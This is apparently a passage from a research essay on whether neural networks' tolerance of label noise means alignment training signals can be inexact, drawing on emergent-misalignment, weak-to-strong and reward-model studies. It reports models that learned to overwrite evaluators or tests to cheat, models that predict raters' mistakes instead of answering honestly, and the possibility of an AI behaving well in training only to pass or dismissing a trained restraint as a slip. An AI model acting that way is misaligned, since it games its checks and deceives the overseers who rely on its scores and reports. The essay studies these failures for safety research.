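The examples may not need to have malice in common. *Position* (2026), a critique of research in this area, reports that training on unusual but harmless aesthetic preferences made 5.9% of a model's coherent answers misaligned, compared with 4.0% in earlier work on deliberately insecure code. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones caused more. These results are compatible with the idea that the examples push a model in a consistent direction, but they make it harder to predict which datasets will push it in a harmful one.

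The control with innocent requests is also weaker than it first appeared. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and found that 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test prompts mentioned preparing class materials and a legitimate purpose. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers. An innocent explanation in the training data can therefore limit where the misbehaviour appears, but does not always prevent it.

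Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models misbehaved more when a test prompt more closely resembled the training data. The average rank correlation between misbehaviour and a prompt's distance from that data was −0.73. They found no general direction of misalignment that carries over from one misaligned model to another, and they reject the idea that models acquire an evil persona. Bad examples could still push each model in a consistent direction, but that direction depends on the model and the data.

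It is also hard to tell which errors will cancel. Wang and colleagues found that wrong answers in mathematics caused broad misalignment too, when every training answer was wrong. Such answers can be wrong in many different ways, and may have little in common except being wrong. A language model has been trained on many descriptions of liars and bad advisers, so it may be able to use that common feature where a digit classifier could not. Errors that look random to the people who check the data may therefore share a feature the model can learn, and so fail to cancel. A good test would train copies of the same language model on either careless or deliberately harmful mistakes, in equal numbers and at several shares of the data, and compare how broadly each kind changes behaviour.

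## Does tolerance of noise show that alignment objectives can be loose?

Simplicia's question in Davis's dialogue, why biased human ratings should do more than slightly reduce performance, rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Networks learn the intended function even from very noisy training signals.
2. The errors in human feedback are relevantly like that noise.
3. What holds for accuracy on a test also holds for systems that act and search.
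4. The error that remains is small enough to accept.

If all four premises are true, an alignment objective need not be exact. The digit experiment directly tests only the claim that networks learn from noisy signals, so the other three premises need their own evidence.

### Whether networks learn the intended function

The evidence of tolerance goes well beyond digits. Plesner and colleagues trained a model to write programs under random error, using 25 combinations of false positive and false negative rates from 5% to 50%. The best score during training was about 89% when both rates were 5%, and at least 84% in 23 of the 25 combinations. Most of these figures come from single runs, and using each run's best score makes the noisy runs look better, but the model clearly tolerated a lot of error.

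When both error rates were 50%, the verdicts carried no information about which programs were correct, yet the best score was 78%, compared with about 49% before training. Something else must have improved the score, perhaps the noise-free formatting penalty. So a high score after noisy training doesn't prove that the model learned the intended function from the signal.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that developers don't need a very precise loss to produce general capabilities, because these capabilities lower almost any training loss, but that goals may be different. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that reality corrects a system's false beliefs, because they lead to wrong predictions, but that nothing similar corrects a goal that matches the intended one in training and departs from it elsewhere. On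 this view, experiments with noisy labels measure how robustly networks acquire skills and are weak evidence about goals.

One could reply that following instructions and judging what people would want are also skills that language models learn from text. The weak-to-strong experiments support this a little, since students beat their teachers even at predicting which answers people prefer. But the gains were smallest on that task, roughly as one would expect if the objection were right.

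The reason networks tolerate noise is also unclear. One commenter pointed out that the results fit two explanations about equally well. Networks might be good at inferring what the labelers meant, in which case a few mistaken rewards should do little harm. Or they might learn whichever rule their design and training method favour, with only weak influence from the data, and that rule may not be the intended one. The digit experiment can't separate these explanations, because the shape of a 7 is both what the labelers meant and easy for a network to learn.

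### Whether raters' errors resemble random noise

Averaging protects a reward model from raters' careless mistakes, just as it protects a digit classifier. But human raters also make what item 20 of Yudkowsky's list calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Because these errors are predictable, the best explanation of the ratings also predicts them. A system that learned this explanation would know which bad outputs get high ratings. Yudkowsky concludes that perfectly learning and maximizing such ratings would kill the raters.

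In an online discussion of item 20, one commenter cited the digit experiment as evidence that the problem is not an obvious lethality. The networks had still classified digits well when the researchers biased the wrong labels towards easily confused classes. Another commenter replied that the researchers always kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one, and that accuracy fell to about 50% when the correct label and a wrong one were equally common. On this reading, the experiment is consistent with Yudkowsky's view, because the network learned whichever label was most common.

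The first commenter was not persuaded, arguing that often mislabeling a digit in the same direction is also an error that can be described compactly, so if item 20 were right, more of this mislabeling should have done noticeably more harm. The critic answered that scoring only a network's top answer hides the harm until the wrong label overtakes the correct one. That explanation is also incomplete, because someone else noticed that accuracy on one chart fell steadily while the correct label was still ahead, which suggests that the network was also short of data.

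Rolnick and colleagues biased the errors by class, so their experiment never included a recognizable group of images for which a wrong label was the most common. That condition matters most for human feedback, because raters can be mostly wrong about a recognizable kind of output. When they compare two answers, the wrong one becomes the majority choice with just over half of the votes. Raters who mistook a robot hand in front of a ball for a grasp were wrong about every case of this kind, and the policy learned that behaviour.

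So the premise is true of careless mistakes, and of biases too weak to change which answer most raters prefer. It is false when most raters prefer the worse answer. Nobody seems to know how often that happens in a typical preference dataset, and we can't tell from the overall rate of disagreement.

Using AI judges in place of people doesn't make the errors independent. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine frontier models acting as judges provide only about two effective votes. By the usual formula, n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ are worth

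n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Two votes from nine judges would then imply a correlation of about 0.44, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 2.3 independent ones.

### Predicting a rater or sharing the rater's judgement

Even if the raters' errors are predictable, a model might not learn them. Paul Christiano illustrated this in 2015 with two systems that label videos. One predicts what label a person would give, while the other judges what the video shows, in roughly the way a person would. They agree on ordinary videos but could differ on one that shows only a written offer of $100 to anyone who classifies it as an apple. The first might answer "apple" because it predicts that the person will take the money. The second would not, because the video shows no apple.

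Christiano develops the problem in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*. Suppose developers train an AI to make money and also to answer questions about the world, using only questions that people can answer reliably. They hope it will learn to report honestly what it knows, but it could instead learn to predict what a person would answer, which scores just as well in training. The two policies differ on questions that people can't answer. If asked why it expects a merger that nobody has announced, an honest AI would give its evidence, while an AI that predicts human answers would give an uninformed person's guess.

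Christiano gives two reasons why training might favour the predictor. An AI that already models people for its main task can reuse that model, whereas honest reporting requires a way to translate its own knowledge into language. And if people make predictable errors in the training answers, the predictor achieves a lower loss than an honest answerer.

Predictable errors in human answers can push a model toward reproducing them. Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no questions and people get 30 of them wrong. Reconstructing the human answers from the true ones requires specifying which 30 to change, which takes about 194 bits (1,000 times the entropy of a 3% chance). A rule that predicts the errors makes the total description shorter if stating the rule takes fewer than 194 bits. With 100,000 questions and the same error rate, the limit is 19,400 bits, so more data leaves room for a more complex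 model of human mistakes. If the errors are random, no rule predicts them and honest answering remains the best fit. Gradient descent doesn't look for the shortest description, so this calculation shows only the direction of the pressure.

The main reply is that pretraining gives a language model the right concepts before any rater is involved. The model has read a lot about what makes an answer true or helpful, but it has never seen this particular labeling process. Using a concept it already has is a smaller step than working out that raters exist and how they think. People are a partial precedent, since they rarely end up caring about the reward circuits in their brains, which most have never heard of.

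Critics answer that the model only has to pick up a simple pattern in the errors, such as labelers overrating confident answers with citations, and doesn't have to understand the labeling process. Pretraining may make this easier, because the internet is full of descriptions of what people fall for.

The weak-to-strong experiments suggest that whether students copy their teachers' errors depends on how easy those errors are to predict. Students ignored some of the errors, but when the researchers showed the teacher's answer beside each question, the students copied nearly all of the answers. The argument from pretraining is therefore most convincing for models that predict people poorly, and it gets weaker as their predictions improve.

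In a discussion about training an AI to seek diamonds, one participant expected imperfect labels to distort the AI's values without replacing them. If the labelers think of diamonds as jewellery, the AI might prefer cut and polished stones to rough ones, but it would still value diamonds. The opposing view was that an AI guided by several imperfect values can still fail badly, because a plan that exploits a flaw in one value will often exploit flaws in the others. I know of no experiment that settles this for values, and the studies of copied errors concern answers to questions.

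Christiano is reasonably optimistic that some training method can handle both of the problems described here, but he sees many other ways the naive strategy could fail.

### From test accuracy to systems that act

Unlike a classifier, a system that acts generates the cases it is scored on, so it can end up producing exactly those that the signal scores wrongly.

Some people doubt that it would do so. One commenter imagines an AI that wants diamonds but has an internal diamond detector that also responds to certain diamond-shaped formations of bacteria. An AI that knows this can foresee that growing the bacteria won't produce diamonds, so it has no reason to grow them. It uses the detector to guide its search for plans and isn't trying to set it off. This seems right when the AI can tell from its other knowledge that the detector is wrong. But a system that has come to value raters' approval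 has no reason to treat undeserved approval as a mistake.

Training also searches for high-scoring outputs, regardless of the AI's own goals. In the 2024 debate, one commenter predicted that if developers stop training at the right moment and grade each step of the work instead of its result, stronger models trained by the same weak teacher should not get worse on typical tasks, provided the models aren't trying to fail. But performance would level off because training would have to stop so early. The commenter thought it would be more dangerous to reward outcomes in environments with loopholes, and expected real performance there to fall as models became more capable, even with early stopping.

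By October 2026, Gupta and Joshi could draw on several experiments with loopholes of this sort.

| Source of the reward | Result |
|---|---|
| An evaluator that the policy could overwrite | One small model cheated in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of problems |
| Tests that the policy could overwrite | 2 of 8 models learned to cheat, and their true reward stopped improving |
| The same kind of tests, after training on examples of which 1.2% contained cheating | 2 of 6 models began to cheat within 100 steps, and their true reward collapsed |
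| A language model that judged answers right or wrong | 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers |

These results fit the warning about outcome rewards fairly well, although most of the models that could overwrite their tests never learned to. Capability seems to matter, because a policy that is too weak to produce an exploit can't be rewarded for it. But Llama-3.1-8B resisted cheating where Qwen models of similar size did not, so size alone doesn't reliably predict cheating.

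The reassuring half of the prediction has been tested less. The plateaus in the arithmetic experiments came from a faulty verifier, not from early stopping. Grading individual steps has also gone wrong in one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, where a policy's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 71% to 31% when a model trained to grade reasoning steps supplied the reward. But that study used the grader's scores to reward the whole answer, so it isn't a clean test of the commenter's proposal. Early stopping also needs a trusted measurement, which a biased rater cannot supply.

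A high share of correct rewards at the start of training can also be misleading. Some researchers train a model without an answer key by treating its own most common answer to each problem as correct. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which only 37% of these answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a model tries a problem 100 times. It gives the correct answer 5 times, one particular wrong answer 8 times, and other wrong answers that rarely repeat. The 8 attempts with the most common answer are wrongly rewarded and the 5 correct attempts wrongly get nothing, but the other 87 correctly get zero reward.

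Yet in those 13 verdicts the verifier rejects every correct attempt and accepts 8 of the 95 wrong ones, so Youden's index J is about −0.08 and training pushes the model towards the wrong answer. As the model gives that answer more often, the share of mistaken verdicts rises. In one run of this kind, reward accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps while the reward kept climbing. The method can still help on small sets of problems where the most common answer is usually right. By contrast, an image classifier trained on labels that are 87% correct would have no comparable problem unless the errors were concentrated on one kind of image.

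So the premise holds for random errors, which mostly slow reinforcement learning down, but not for errors that the policy can learn to produce.

### How small the remaining error must be

Few people on either side demand perfection. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”* stresses that Yudkowsky calls an AI aligned if it doesn't cause an existential catastrophe, a much lower standard than perfect alignment. Most mistakes are also harmless or reversible, so the premise concerns only errors that people could not undo.

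If such errors are independent and occur with probability p on each action, the chance of getting through n actions without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of a serious error per action | Number of actions | Expected errors | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 0.01 | 99% |

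The 90% accuracy in the digit experiment falls far short of these requirements. Developers also could not confirm the smallest rate by ordinary testing, because to be 95% confident that it is below one in 100 million, they would need about 300 million independent trials without a failure, in conditions that match real use.

An AI must reject catastrophic options even though nobody can safely test whether it will, a problem *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls "generalization without room for mistakes". *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* replies that the AI needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets, not on every input somebody could devise. That is a considerably easier task, but the AI's motives must still carry over correctly to those inputs on the first attempt that matters. The reply also doesn't help with an AI that behaves well in training only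 in order to pass.

The table also assumes that errors are independent. One commenter argued that this assumption is wrong for an advanced system, which would reflect on its own goals and beliefs. A person who suddenly concluded that killing everyone was a good idea would wonder why this decision was so unlike all the others and look for the error. Suppose a system catches 99% of its errors this way. An error rate of 1% per action then falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 actions safely rises from almost zero to 90%.

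Reflection helps with slips because the system can compare them with the goals it otherwise holds. If the goals themselves are wrong, it has no better standard to check them against. It might even conclude that a restraint its developers trained into it was a slip, and disregard it.

Errors that share a cause have a different pattern of risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that training leaves a flaw in the system's goals that would spoil every action. The expected number of bad actions in 1,000 is still ten, but there is now a 99% chance of none and a 1% chance of a thousand. This is much safer than independent errors if a single bad action would be catastrophic, and a flaw that spoils every action would be obvious in testing. A flaw is more worrying if it stays hidden until a rare situation arises and then affects every copy of the system at once. Having copies check one another would not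 help, because they would all make the same mistake.

The commenter concluded that the useful question is how much error developers can tolerate while a system's goals are forming. We can't infer that from accuracy on digits, and I haven't found a convincing estimate from anyone else. The premise is often reasonable for systems whose worst mistakes people can notice and repair, but none of the noise experiments comes near the error rates that matter for systems that could do irreversible harm.

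### Three senses of "exact"

The conclusion that an objective need not be exact is ambiguous, because a training signal can be exact in at least three senses.

- It is right on every case if every label, comparison or reward is the one the designers intended.
- It is right on average in each region if the errors cancel out within every recognizable kind of case. A rescaling that is the same everywhere, such as multiplying all rewards by J, does no harm.
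- It is right in ranking if the best policy that training can reach earns a higher average reward than any worse one.

A signal that is right on every case is also right on average in each region, and a signal that is right on average in each region ranks policies correctly. Neither implication holds in reverse, as the three imperfect verifiers in the table show. Each verifier accepts all correct answers unless otherwise noted.

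| Verifier | Right on every case | Right on average in each region | Right in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses a random 10% of verdicts | no | yes | yes |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers that contain a certain phrase | no | no | yes, if the model can learn to solve more than half of the problems |
| Accepts every wrong answer that contains the phrase | no | no | no, if the model can't solve every problem |

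With the second verifier, a policy that always writes the phrase and never solves anything earns 0.5, while an honest policy that solves 80% of the problems earns 0.8. With the third verifier, the policy that never solves anything earns 1, which is more than the honest policy earns.

The evidence shows that a signal need not be right in every case, or even exactly right on average in each region. In the arithmetic experiments, rejecting a common format and rewarding "python" half of the time each made the average reward for one kind of answer badly wrong, but neither did much lasting harm.

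No experiment shows that correct ranking is unnecessary under strong optimization. The clearest failures, such as the verifier that accepted any answer containing "python", occurred when the signal scored a bad policy at least as high as a good one. Ranking errors do less harm under weak optimization. Gao and colleagues' policies improved at first, before training reached the bad outputs that their reward models scored too highly. The ranking therefore has to be correct for a wider range of policies as optimization gets stronger.

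Exact regional averages are unnecessary, but rankings usually fail because of large regional errors, which an overall error rate can hide. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Zhang, who could predict which coding tasks would produce faulty rewards, concludes that "averages are the wrong resolution" for checking rewards. Repairing the 18 leakiest sets of tests would have removed about half of the wrongly accepted programs.

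### Why a perfect signal might still not be enough

Experiments on noise usually compare training on a noisy signal with training on a clean one, and the best possible result is that the noisy training does as well. If an agent trained on the clean signal would learn to go to red things instead of doors, an agent trained on an equally effective noisy signal will learn the same thing. Tolerance of noise is therefore no evidence that clean training produces what the designers wanted.

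Yudkowsky thinks even an exact objective often would not be enough. He argues in item 16 of his list that training on an exact loss function doesn't make a system pursue that loss in new environments. His example is human evolution, which selected strictly for passing on genes but produced people who use contraception. This is only one case, and natural selection differs from gradient descent in many ways, so people dispute how far it applies to AI. In item 18 he raises a more basic difficulty, which is that a reward from people is unreliable for any output that deceives them. A perfect signal may therefore not exist for a sufficiently capable system.

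The most direct experimental evidence comes from Azarbal and colleagues, who found that training on honest solutions to coding tasks made a model cheat more. One worry was that some of the 146 solutions weren't honest. In response to a commenter, Azarbal reported reading many of them and removing two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed. The effect had also appeared earlier in a multiple-choice version of the task, which didn't need a judge.

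The cause is less certain. One commenter, who had encouraged the research, takes the result as support for the idea that rewards reinforce the reasoning behind an answer as well as the answer. In about a fifth of the reasoning traces, the model pointed out that a test was wrong, so training may have taught it to look for faulty tests. Another commenter noted that training strengthens whatever computation most easily produces the same text, which need not be the one that originally produced it. Training on the answers without the reasoning would help settle the question, and Azarbal agreed that this experiment would be valuable.

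Azarbal has since described a method that makes good use of the effect. The model produces answers under instructions that discourage misbehaviour, and developers then train it on those answers paired with more permissive instructions. The aim is for the good behaviour to persist when the instructions no longer ask for it. Developers can therefore influence what a model learns by changing the instructions around an answer, without making the reward more exact.
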